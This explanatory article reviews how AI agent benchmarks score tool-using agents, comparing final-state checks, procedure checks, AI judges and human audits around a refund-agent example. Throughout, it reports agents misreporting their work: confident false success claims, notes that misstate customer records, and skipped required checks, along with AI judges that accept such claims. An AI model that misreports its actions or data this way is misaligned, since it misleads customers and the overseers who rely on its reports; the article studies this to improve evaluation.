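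The experiment also tested what happens when a program blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, including from 0.596 to 0.867 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A stricter version could end the run after repeated violations, leaving the agent no chance to correct its mistake. Three models scored lower under this version than without any enforcement.

Rules can cover answers as well as actions. In another test, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public code repositories, and required every name and number in the answer to appear in a tool result. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those correct answers met the requirement. The models had probably memorised some of the code, since they were right less often about less popular repositories.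 A shop's agent that answered from memory in this way would give wrong answers as soon as the policy changed. However, an agent that refuses to answer always passes this rule, because a refusal contains no names or numbers to check.

### Calls that fail along the way

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether the software could carry out each call when the agent made it. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any values it refers to are available, and the system is in a state that permits the call. A prefix, meaning the first *k* calls of a run, is executable if all of those calls are. A program can check this without a reference path or an AI judge.

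Suppose the refund agent makes five calls. It verifies the customer, tries to issue a refund with an order number it has made up, gets the order, issues the refund correctly and closes the ticket. The tool rejects the second call, so the "first-error depth" is 2. If *d* is this depth and *T* is the number of calls, the share of the run before the first error is

(d − 1) / T = (2 − 1) / 5 = 0.2

A run without errors scores 1. The final records are correct in both cases, so a final-state check can't distinguish this agent from one that got everything right the first time.

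Such recoveries can be very common. Rezaeian and colleagues gave Llama-4 Maverick 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and had it follow an unchecked plan. It completed 148 tasks, but made an invalid call before completing 138 of them. GPT-5.4 completed 94% of the same tasks whether or not an AI verifier checked the plan first, but the share of its runs with no invalid calls rose from 47% without the check to 94% with it.

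Checking the plan did not consistently help on the airline and shop tasks of τ³-bench. There, GPT-5.4 made the fewest invalid calls when it worked without a plan, with none in 95% of those runs. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made in advance may go out of date as the customer replies and the records change, though they didn't test this.

A rejected refund call is a minor fault because no money moves. Invalid calls matter more when each attempt costs money or when a failure halfway through leaves a job unfinished. The measure also misses any violation that the tool doesn't prevent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an airline tool that checks only whether a reservation exists before cancelling it, so the cancellation goes through without an error even when the airline's policy forbids it. Similarly, the late-check run is fully executable if the refund tool accepts calls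 for unverified customers.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Neither the final records nor the order of calls shows whether the agent told the truth. Cao and colleagues therefore compare what the agent did and said with the policy and the tool results. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four consistency checks:

| Check | What it compares | Failure in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the rules | The agent pays before the identity check. |
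| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the rules with the rules | The agent says that the 30 days run from the order date. |
| Execution consistency | Claims about actions with the actual calls | The agent says it has paid but never calls the refund tool. |
| Data faithfulness | Statements about data with the tool results | The record gives 6 March, but the agent says the parcel arrived on the 4th. |

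Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered every question. As in ThinkingBox, the verdict is a product of ones and zeros, which here includes the benchmark's ordinary verdict, U:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

The first four I terms are the checks in the table, in order, and the last two are the checks on wishes and questions. Cao and colleagues call this a gate, because good marks elsewhere can't make up for a violation. A run with U = 1 and U′ = 0 is a corrupt success.

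They applied the gate to the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents. Each agent attempted every task four times. GPT-4.1 played the customer, and GPT-5 judged the runs after reading the policy, the answer key and the full transcript. The table gives the success rate per attempt and pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed.

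| Agent and tasks | Success (%) | Success after the gate (%) | pass^4 (%) | pass^4 after the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79 | 58 | 58 | 24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61 | 27 | 31 | 4 |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68 | 16 | 46 | 3 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 18 | 2 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the tasks. The gate also changed the ranking on the shop tasks, where Mistral beat Kimi by 68% to 61% under the ordinary check but lost by 16% to 27% after the gate. A company that chose between them on final records alone would have picked the model that broke more rules and misinformed more customers.

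Some of the corrupt successes would have done real damage. In one, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as a Gold member in its note to the human colleague taking over. The benchmark passed the run because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague might well have trusted the note and given her compensation she wasn't owed. In another, Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that one of them left at 5 pm, when the tool had returned 11 pm.

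People reviewed a random sample of 150 errors reported by the judge and confirmed 134 of them (89.3%). They also read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. For two types of error that involve unnecessary or forbidden actions, a program compared the agent's calls with the expected ones and confirmed about 90% of the judge's reports.

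All of these checks measure precision, the share of reported violations that were real. Cao and colleagues didn't similarly review the runs the judge cleared, so the checks provide much less information about violations it missed, and the true share of corrupt successes could be higher than reported. Another weakness is that GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of competing models.

The gate gives all violations equal weight, which makes the figures hard to interpret. One violation was a reply from Kimi that basic economy tickets can't be modified, which left out that the customer could upgrade the cabin. The gate counts that omission as heavily as the wrong departure time. A business would probably overestimate the damage if it read the 27% to 78% as the share of "successful" cases it would have to correct. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work. The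 models tested are also no longer current.

A few of the failures were the benchmark's fault. A customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket, and the agent correctly refused, then found her a new flight for $186. She agreed to the booking in a message that also ended the simulation, so the agent had no chance to make it. Execution consistency counted the missing booking as a violation. Had the agent been able to book, the ordinary check would have failed the run, because the answer key didn't allow any change to the database. (The agent had made a real mistake earlier, when it tried to transfer her to a colleague after she had ruled that out.)

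### Skipped checks that happened not to matter

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where an agent changes data without the information it needed to decide whether the change was allowed, but the final records are still correct. In the paper's main example, an airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says she booked that morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If she's telling the truth, the outcome is correct, but the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied. The agent that guesses a refund is due and happens to be right has the same fault.

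Their method uses ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into small programs, one or more for each tool that changes data. For the 24-hour rule, the program looks up the reservation and compares its date with the current time. To test a finished run, Rabinovich and colleagues go through these steps:

1. They find each call that changed data, such as a cancellation.
2. They run the matching policy program with the same arguments and note which information it looks up.
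3. They search the earlier part of the run for that lookup, or for another one that returned the same information.
4. If there is none and the final records are correct, they count a near miss.

The third step allows for different routes. If a policy requires the agent to confirm that a flight is available, the agent can call the flight-status tool or find the flight in search results.

They tested six models on 50 corrected airline tasks from τ²-bench, with four attempts at each. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed data:

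| Model | Runs that changed data | Near misses among those runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 98 | 17.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 85 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4 |

These totals include failed runs, so the share among successful runs must be higher. For example, Qwen2.5-72b changed data in 144 of its 200 runs but succeeded in only about 78.

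Agents most often skipped a check when they changed the flights on a reservation. Many never confirmed that the new flight was available. Others relied on the payment method recorded in the original reservation without checking that the customer's account still held it and that it was valid. Agents skipped the flight-status tool more than any other lookup, and it was one of two tools that the researchers had added to the benchmark. The rates of skipped checks might have been lower with the original tools and a rule that agents could check in fewer ways.

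The results also depend heavily on the code that searches the runs for near misses. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all of those labels. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of its reports were false alarms. Claude's perfect score is based on only about 28 near misses, one person's labels and two of the six agents, so it may not hold for the other four.

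These rates are far below the 27% to 78% that Cao and colleagues report, mainly because the near-miss test covers much less. It counts only missing lookups before a change, so it ignores misleading statements and doesn't show whether the agent correctly used the information it looked up.

Studies of models newer than those Rabinovich and colleagues tested count individual writes instead of runs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that 33.8% of GPT-5.4's writes in passing runs lacked a required lookup, compared with 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the figures for an ordinary agent were 25.4% on airline tasks and 47.6% on shop tasks. These figures can't be compared directly with the figures for runs, because one run may contain several writes, but the newer models evidently still skip required checks.

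### Outcomes or procedures?

Li and colleagues designed ThinkingBox to judge outcomes rather than compare an agent's steps with a reference path. An agent may look up records in a different order, recover from a failed call or ask the customer an extra question and still do the job properly, so they removed tasks whose checks depended on the order of tool calls. In the order-first refund, for example, an in-order match would fail an agent that had done nothing wrong.

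Cao and colleagues and Rabinovich and colleagues object that checking only outcomes misses violations. Their evidence is good, though the exact rates are uncertain. Elkoussy and Perez go further and argue that in safety-critical work the procedure is part of what makes a result correct. For example, they would not call a medical agent correct if it gave the right recommendation but skipped a required check for dangerous drug combinations or conditions.

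The two sides are closer than they seem, because the critics of outcome checks don't need a fixed path either. Rabinovich and colleagues accept any lookup that provides the necessary information, and Cao and colleagues compare actions with the policy. The case against reference paths is therefore no argument against rules. A tester could add them to ThinkingBox's verdict as further factors. For the refund, these would be enough to deal with all four runs in the first table:

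- The final records match the answer key.
- The agent issues no refund until an identity check has succeeded.
- The agent issues at most one successful refund for the order.

The extra-lookup and order-first runs pass, while the no-check and late-check runs fail. The agent remains free to read the order whenever it likes.

Outcome checks can catch a skipped identity check if the tester includes an impostor. An agent that skips the check will pay the wrong person, and the payment will appear in the final records. Zhao and Lin's pairs of permitted and forbidden requests work on this principle. Testers should include such cases because they show whether a skipped check leads to harm. But the tester needs at least one case for every rule, and an agent that skips the check only occasionally may happen to perform it when the impostor asks. After release, the shop can't choose its customers, and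 nearly all of them will be genuine, so a skipped check will rarely change the outcome. A rule that examines the agent's steps can detect the skipped check in any of those conversations.

The path matters most when a step protects against a problem that didn't occur in the case being evaluated, such as an identity check when the customer is honest. It also matters when the step itself does harm, such as opening another customer's records. If a step is only a way to reach the result, the evaluator can leave the choice of step to the agent.

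Writing the rules takes work, and a bad rule can fail good runs just as a reference path can. For example, a shop's rule that the agent must call "get order" before every refund would fail an agent that had found the delivery date in a list of the customer's orders. Elkoussy and Perez expect experts in each field to write the rules. *Willful Disobedience* describes AgentPex, a Microsoft tool that uses AI to extract rules from an agent's instructions, and tests it on 424 trajectories from τ²-bench. Automatic extraction saves effort, but someone still has to check that the extracted rules match the policy.

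Rules on order and prohibited actions also miss a large share of corrupt successes. In Cao and colleagues' review of the airline cases, false or unsupported statements about the policy or the data made up 65% of Kimi's errors, 55% of Mistral's and 35% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 made its calls in a reasonable order when it looked up the customer's profile and then handed over the case. To find the error, someone has to compare the note with the profile, which lists the customer as "regular", not "Gold".

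## Can another AI model judge the agent's work?

An AI judge is a language model that reads an episode and grades it. It can compare an agent's note with a customer's profile without anyone writing a program for that case. It is also cheap. Im paid $0.64 to have a small model read 120 full transcripts four times each. Judges do well on narrow questions when they are given the evidence, but they are much less reliable on the general question of whether an agent handled a request correctly.

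### How a judge is set up

The tester first decides what the judge gets to see. In the refund case, each addition lets it notice more.

| The judge sees | It can notice that | It can't tell whether |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the final reply | The agent never answered the question | The agent ordered the refund |
| The whole conversation and the tool log | The agent announced a refund without calling the refund tool | The shop counts from the order or from the delivery |
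| The policy as well | The agent counted from the wrong date | Its own reading of an unclear rule is right |
| The answer key as well | The agent departed from the expected result | The key is right |
| The live records, through its own tools | The tool reported success but the refund isn't there | The refund was due, unless it also has the policy |

The tester then writes the question for the judge. "Did the agent complete the task?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as completing it. With a rubric, the judge checks one thing at a time, such as whether an identity check succeeded before the refund. Most judges return a pass or a fail with a short reason, but some return a score. Researchers often summarise scores with AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect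 judge gets 1.

Finally, the tester compares the judge's verdicts with people's labels on a sample of episodes. The overall agreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. If 90 of 100 refunds are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but misses all 10 wrong ones. The tester therefore needs to measure both the share of wrong episodes that the judge passes and the share of right ones that it fails.

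An earlier study, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 judges on 1,302 attempts at website tasks by four models. Experts had labeled the attempts. No judge reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge passed had failed according to the experts. The judges often accepted the agent's account of its own work. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed each time, but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt.

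The benchmarks' own scoring programs had a precision of 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful. The best judge by precision, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of them. One program rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because the answer key contained only the park's name. The main reason to use a judge is that it can easily recognise such answers as equivalent.

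### What a judge missed in 2,160 episodes

Im tested judges on work closer to the refund case. The study covers 90 airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents. Each agent attempted each task three times under four set-ups, which makes 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators graded all of them:

- final-state scoring against the answer key;
- a GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the conversation and the tool log;
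- the same judge with the company's policy added;
- a two-fact rule, which checks only whether the task called for a write and whether the agent made one.

The judge without the policy read every episode twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them. But it agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that final-state scoring marked as failures, and failed 17 of the other 1,153.

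By these counts, the judge passed about 96% of episodes, which makes its consistency much less impressive. Two evaluators that each passed 96% of episodes at random would agree about 92% of the time. An evaluator that passed every episode unread would have agreed with final-state scoring on 53.4% of them, so reading the conversations raised the judge's agreement by less than three percentage points.

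Final-state scoring can be wrong too, so two people labelled a sample of 120 episodes for how the agent handled the request, whether it followed policy, and its decision whether to write. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes.

On the handling of the request, Im reports a false-pass rate of 39.9% for the judge and a false-fail rate of 1.8%. These figures are shares of all episodes, since together with the 58.4% agreement they add up to 100%, apart from rounding. By the weighted labels, 43.2% of episodes were wrong. The judge therefore passed 39.9 / 43.2 = 92% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for the other evaluators gives this table:

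| Evaluator | Agreement with people (%) | Wrong episodes passed (%) | Right episodes failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 82 | 16 | 20 |
| Two-fact rule | 77 | 50 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 58 | 92 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge with policy | 62 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 74 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with policy | 58 | 0 | 74 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger reasoning model, judged only the 120 labelled episodes. It read full transcripts, while the small judge read shortened ones. However, giving the small judge full transcripts changed its results very little.

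The sample included 11 forbidden writes. The small judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that people had found correct in every respect. The policy seems to have made the stronger judge more likely to fail any episode, correct or not, so a shop that used it would have to review many correct refunds.

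The two-fact rule also caught all 11, but this was guaranteed, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if the task called for no write and the agent made one, which is what the rule checks. A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which people thought the agent's decision about writing was wrong. Final-state scoring caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy 34, the two-fact rule 24 and the small judge 8. In 25 of the 29 episodes that the rule missed, a write was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule would miss a refund of $102 instead of $120 for the same reason.

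Applying the rule also requires knowing whether a request calls for a write. Im suggests that a business could specify this for each type of request. That would work for "where is my parcel?", which never calls for a refund. But with a 30-day refund limit, the same refund request could be valid on day 29 and invalid on day 31, so somebody still has to count the days.

### How far the human labels can be trusted

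The two annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes and settled these by discussion. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.69 on handling the request and 0.48 on the decision to write. They initially agreed on policy compliance in 65% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.32, then met to clarify the criteria and labelled that question again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa fell slightly to 0.31 because both now answered "compliant" more often.

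No evaluator did well on policy compliance. The four in the main experiment agreed with the final labels on 60% to 67% of episodes, while an evaluator that always answered "compliant" would have scored 69%. The labels are too uncertain to show which evaluator is best at spotting broken rules, and Im doesn't rank them. Under the revised criteria, compliance also depended on the state at the end of the conversation, and missteps that the agent had corrected didn't count against it. An agent that skipped an identity check with a genuine customer might therefore count as compliant.

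The two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. Neither saw the evaluators' verdicts while labelling, and Im has published the original labels. The main results held when only the labels they had independently agreed on were used. A bigger limitation is that there were only 11 forbidden writes. Even if these cases were independent, a judge that passed all of them could have a true pass rate as low as 72%. All the judges came from OpenAI, which has since released newer models.

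### Checks before the agent writes

A judge that reads finished conversations can only report a wrong refund. Im also tested whether a second model could prevent forbidden writes by checking each one before it reached the database. GPT-4.1-mini did the checking, with the policy in its instructions. The four set-ups were:

1. No check.
2. The checker recorded its objection, but the write went ahead.
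3. The agent got the objection and up to two chances to revise the write. The last version went ahead even if the checker still objected.
4. As in the third set-up, but a write that still failed was blocked and the episode ended with a handover to a person.

Without checks, 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%) contained a forbidden write. Of these, 58 were among the 300 airline episodes and 2 were among the 240 shop episodes. The airline tasks more often involve requests that the policy forbids.

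The strictest set-up did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. Its most promising result was for GPT-4.1-mini on the airline tasks. In 11 matched pairs of episodes, only the unchecked agent made a forbidden write, and in 4 pairs only the checked agent did. A difference that large could easily be chance. On the shop tasks, GPT-4.1 seemed to do worse with the checks. By the two-fact rule, 17 episodes went from success to failure and 4 went from failure to success, but this difference was not significant either after correcting for eight tests.

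Two of the failures at the shop happened because the checker didn't see the whole conversation. It read a digest in which each message was cut to 800 characters. In one episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the checker never saw it and kept rejecting a legitimate change on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the status. In the other, the digest had grown too long, so the software dropped the older messages, including the customer's identity check. The checker then objected that the agent hadn't authenticated the customer.

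About 59% of the shop's tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of the airline's, so the shop's checker probably lost evidence more often. Im traced only these cases and did not rerun the experiment with a repaired digest. The experiment is a fair test of this checker, but it provides little evidence of how well a checker with the full record would do.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a controlled experiment with judges that check one value in a tool call at a time, such as an order number. In one real case, the agent had copied a vehicle's ID correctly from a long search result, but the judges' copy of that result ended before the ID appeared, and all four judges rejected the ID.

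In the controlled test, a list contained the correct value and several wrong ones, and only their order changed. When the correct entry was near the top, where the judges could see it, AUROC ranged from 0.92 to nearly 1. When it was low enough to be cut from what the judges saw, AUROC dropped to between 0.40 and 0.49 because they preferred a wrong value that was still visible. Three of the judges were also tested with the full history, and each reached at least 0.98.

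However, even with the full context, judges were less likely to accept a correct default value that the user hadn't mentioned. Ma and colleagues got better results by having a separate model read the full history, without seeing the agent's proposed value, and write a note on what the value should be and why. Given this note, the judges reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the controlled test.

A shop could do something similar by having a program write a note for the judge, such as "delivered 6 March, day 29, refund $120", before the judge sees the agent's decision. But a judge will tend to follow the note even when it is wrong. In another test, the researchers showed four judges passages from the history that contained an incorrect value the agent had proposed. Three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values.

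### Do judges reward confident endings?

False successes are especially worrying because the agent's last message is designed to reassure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) collected 9,876 published τ²-bench episodes from eight model families and sorted the failures by how they ended.

| Tasks | Failed episodes | False success (%) | Honest failure (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
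| Airline | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Shop | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Phone support | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |
| All | 1,730 | 36 | 44 | 20 |

In the phone tasks, the simulated customer can check whether the phone works, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani had only one set of such tasks and treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

The study also covers 1,879 failed episodes from AppWorld, where agents record whether they succeeded. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of these failures. This figure excludes episodes that ended without a record and two agent designs that always record success, so it isn't the rate for AppWorld as a whole.

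Five judge models then rated a sample of 295 τ²-bench episodes. Their AUROC for telling false successes from real ones ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, depending on the model and the setup. The setups included a checklist, a step-by-step review and a version of the episode with the agent's own messages removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, when it read the episode without the closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the task's expected actions, so even a description of the right answer didn't make it a reliable judge.

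Simple detectors that count words and pairs of words scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. Advani argues that judges treat a confident ending as evidence of success, while a detector trained on known outcomes can learn to give it less weight.

The best evidence that a confident closing message can mislead an AI judge comes from a small experiment. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they confidently claimed success, and nothing else in the episodes changed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of the 45 cases where the original message had clearly admitted failure, and kept it in the other 34.

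Hiding the confident endings did not fix the judges. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.57 to 0.55. The judges evidently had another difficulty as well, perhaps in working out what the database should have contained.

### How good are the word detectors?

The comparison with detectors is weaker because the detectors look for patterns in the same messages that were used to label the episodes. Advani labelled a failed episode as a false success if its last message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot". A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases hardly changed the detectors' score, however, so they weren't simply repeating the labelling rule.

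The mix of tasks may have helped the detectors more. Phone support made up 44% of the successful episodes but only 15 of the 616 false successes. If the test pooled all three kinds of task, as the description suggests, a detector that only recognised phone-support conversations would get an AUROC of about 0.71. Advani balanced the judges' sample across the kinds of task, so the judges had less of this help.

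The detectors also transferred poorly. When Advani left either the airline or the shop tasks out of training and tested on them, AUROC averaged only 0.66 to 0.70, not far above the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting raised the simplest detector's AUROC to 0.83 but lowered a more complex one's to 0.54. Anyone who wants such a detector will probably need to label some of their own episodes first.

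Advani also reports that the detector found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review, but this ratio isn't a fair comparison. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test episodes and 45% of the judge's. When each flagged 10% of episodes, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%, but even a perfect judge could have found only 22%.

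The best detector scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but every episode in that test had failed. The detector was separating agents that recorded success from agents that recorded failure, which anyone could do by reading the record. The result doesn't show that the detector can tell a false success from a real one.

A word detector is still a sensible alarm because it takes about a millisecond per episode, compared with roughly four seconds for a judge. But it can't verify a refund, and half the episodes it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms.

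### Where judges do better

Several studies from autumn 2026 report much higher agreement between judges and people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge decided whether agents had met individual criteria and matched human judgement on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, agreement on individual criteria was 95.7%. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three judges gave broader verdicts on agents that work through a screen. They sorted 126 attempts into failures, real successes and two kinds of success without proper evidence, and matched people on 88% to 92% of the attempts.

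These judges had more specific instructions than "did the agent succeed?", which probably explains much of the difference from Im's results. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, three judges agreed strongly with people on narrow checks, such as those for file access and excessive use of resources. The same judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to work out the combined effect of every action in a long log. Deciding whether a refund agent acted correctly can require the same work.

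An answer key can help because the judge doesn't have to work out the right result itself. In Cao and colleagues' Procedure-Aware Evaluation, the judge had the key, and people confirmed 89% of the errors it reported.

An answer key doesn't help every judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges the tool calls that agents had proposed for 3,808 invented business tasks. The judges scored the choice of tools, the arguments, the order and the coverage of the request, with and without a key listing the correct calls. *AgentJudgeBench* then compared their scores with a program's. The key brought the scores of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B closer to the program's, but moved those of GPT-5.4 further away by 1.5 points and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points.

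The researchers suggest that the stronger judges followed the key too closely and marked down harmless differences in order. They also gave Gemini keys from unrelated tasks, and it did no worse than with the right ones. They take this as support for their explanation, but a judge that followed an unrelated key should have rejected almost everything. The instructions that came with the key may have changed how strictly Gemini graded, whatever the key contained.

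Judges without the key also lost accuracy faster as the requests became vaguer. On the hardest requests, all six judges had roughly 77% to 82% agreement with the program's scores for most of the agents tested, so choosing a larger judge made little difference.

Another approach is to give the judge tools to check the agent's work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories. In some tasks, judges inspect files, databases and office documents restored to the state in which the agent left them. In others, they can search the web. The benchmark scores judges by F1, which combines the share of passed attempts that had succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the judge passed.

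| Judge | Average F1 without tools | Average F1 with tools | Gain on database tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 6.4 |

The large average gain of about 13 points came mostly from tasks less like the refund case, particularly presentations, where the two judges gained 31 and 25 points. A judge can often tell from the slide itself whether the agent moved a title. The tools helped least on the database tasks, which are closest to the refund case. GPT-5-mini's F1 there rose from 65.5 to 67.3. If half the attempts succeeded, as the researchers roughly intended, a judge that passed everything would score about 67.

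A judge with access to the records can check whether a refund was issued, but it still has to work out whether the refund was due. That may be why the tools helped so little on database tasks, though the benchmark doesn't test this explanation. Tools also didn't make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

### When a verdict carries information

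A judge's pass is informative only if the judge passes correct episodes much more often than wrong ones. In Im's weighted sample, 43% of episodes were wrong. Among the episodes that the GPT-4.1-mini judge passed, 42% were wrong, so its approval was almost uninformative. Among those that GPT-5.6 Sol passed when judging without the policy, 23% were wrong.

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed no wrong episodes in the sample, but it passed only about 15% of all episodes. Of those it failed, 51% were wrong, only slightly more than the 43% in the whole sample. A business could accept its passes and send the rest to human reviewers, but they would still have to read most of the conversations.

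The tester therefore has to measure both kinds of error, and on work like the agent's real job. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, offers a way to do this without a large set of human labels. The tester takes correct episodes, inserts one fault into a copy of each, and has the judge grade both versions. The useful figure is

discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of clean originals flagged

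Testing a judge only on faulty copies of episodes can be very misleading. Mohammadi inserted faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, and showed a judge only the request and that reply. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty episodes, depending on the type of fault. It couldn't have detected the faults, because its input was the same with and without them, so it was flagging many good replies.

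The wording of the question mattered even when the judge could see every step. For these hidden faults, discrimination was 0.69 when the judge had to assess only the reply and a perfect 1.00 when it was told to check each step. Mohammadi used a small simulated support desk with one inserted fault at a time, so we shouldn't expect a perfect score in real use, but changing the question takes almost no effort.

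Judges are also safer when they don't decide facts that a program can check. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) built a test system, described in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, in which programs inspect the records first. As in ThinkingBox, the judge grades only what the programs can't, such as the quality of the agent's explanation, and can't overturn a failed record check. The developers report that the system's verdicts matched experts' in 95.5% of cases.

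For the refund on day 29, programs can check the amount, the card and whether the identity check came at the right point. The judge is needed for questions such as whether the agent wrongly told the customer that the 30 days run from the order date. Before relying on the judge's answer, the tester should give it many different correct conversations, along with a copy of each that has that false statement added. If the judge passes the originals and fails the altered copies, its verdict on that question is worth using.

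## How often is the evaluation itself wrong?

When researchers recheck benchmark verdicts by hand, they often find that 10% to 30% are wrong. The errors include correct work marked as failing and incorrect work marked as passing, so readers can't assume that an agent's true score is slightly above or slightly below the published one.

### What the audits found

Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks of tool use. Three annotators read the request, tool calls, results, changes to the records and final reply in each run. They disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run.

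| Benchmark | What gives the verdict | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, shop tasks | A program that checks the database and messages | 112 | 9.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | An AI judge with a list of expected claims | 89 | 13.5 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 4 | A program that checks calls and simulated records | 200 | 20.0 |
| LiveMCPBench | An AI judge that works from generated criteria | 95 | 30.5 |

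Neither programs nor AI judges are clearly more accurate. Their error rates also depend on the agent, and the audit used only one agent per benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 on the shop tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 on the rest. A program that is too strict makes more mistakes with a good agent, because a good agent produces more correct runs that the program can wrongly fail.

Some of the 92 disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. The annotators judged whether the agent had achieved the user's objective, which is a poor standard when the policy forbids the request. By that standard, an agent that correctly refuses a refund on day 31 has failed.

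For agents that operate websites and desktop programs, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* rechecked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 16 of them the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was impossible. These 23 runs are 15.3% of the failures (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0). Another five runs were unclear. The error rate ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks fields in a business database, to 5 of 23 on both WebArena and AssistantBench.

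Two AI models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people relabelled 104 difficult ones, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who labelled them. Without screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

An audit that rechecks only failures can't find false passes, so its corrections can only raise scores. Vaghasiya and colleagues also rechecked passes, and on the shop tasks they found eight false fails and three false passes.

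### Why verdicts go wrong

The errors have five main causes, which affect scores differently.

| Cause | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key lists a total of $1,628 when the right answer is $708 | Lowers it, except for agents that make the same mistake |
| Key too strict | A program rejects 0.0441 because the key says 4.41 (per cent) | Lowers it |
| Key too loose | An agent that does nothing passes | Raises it |
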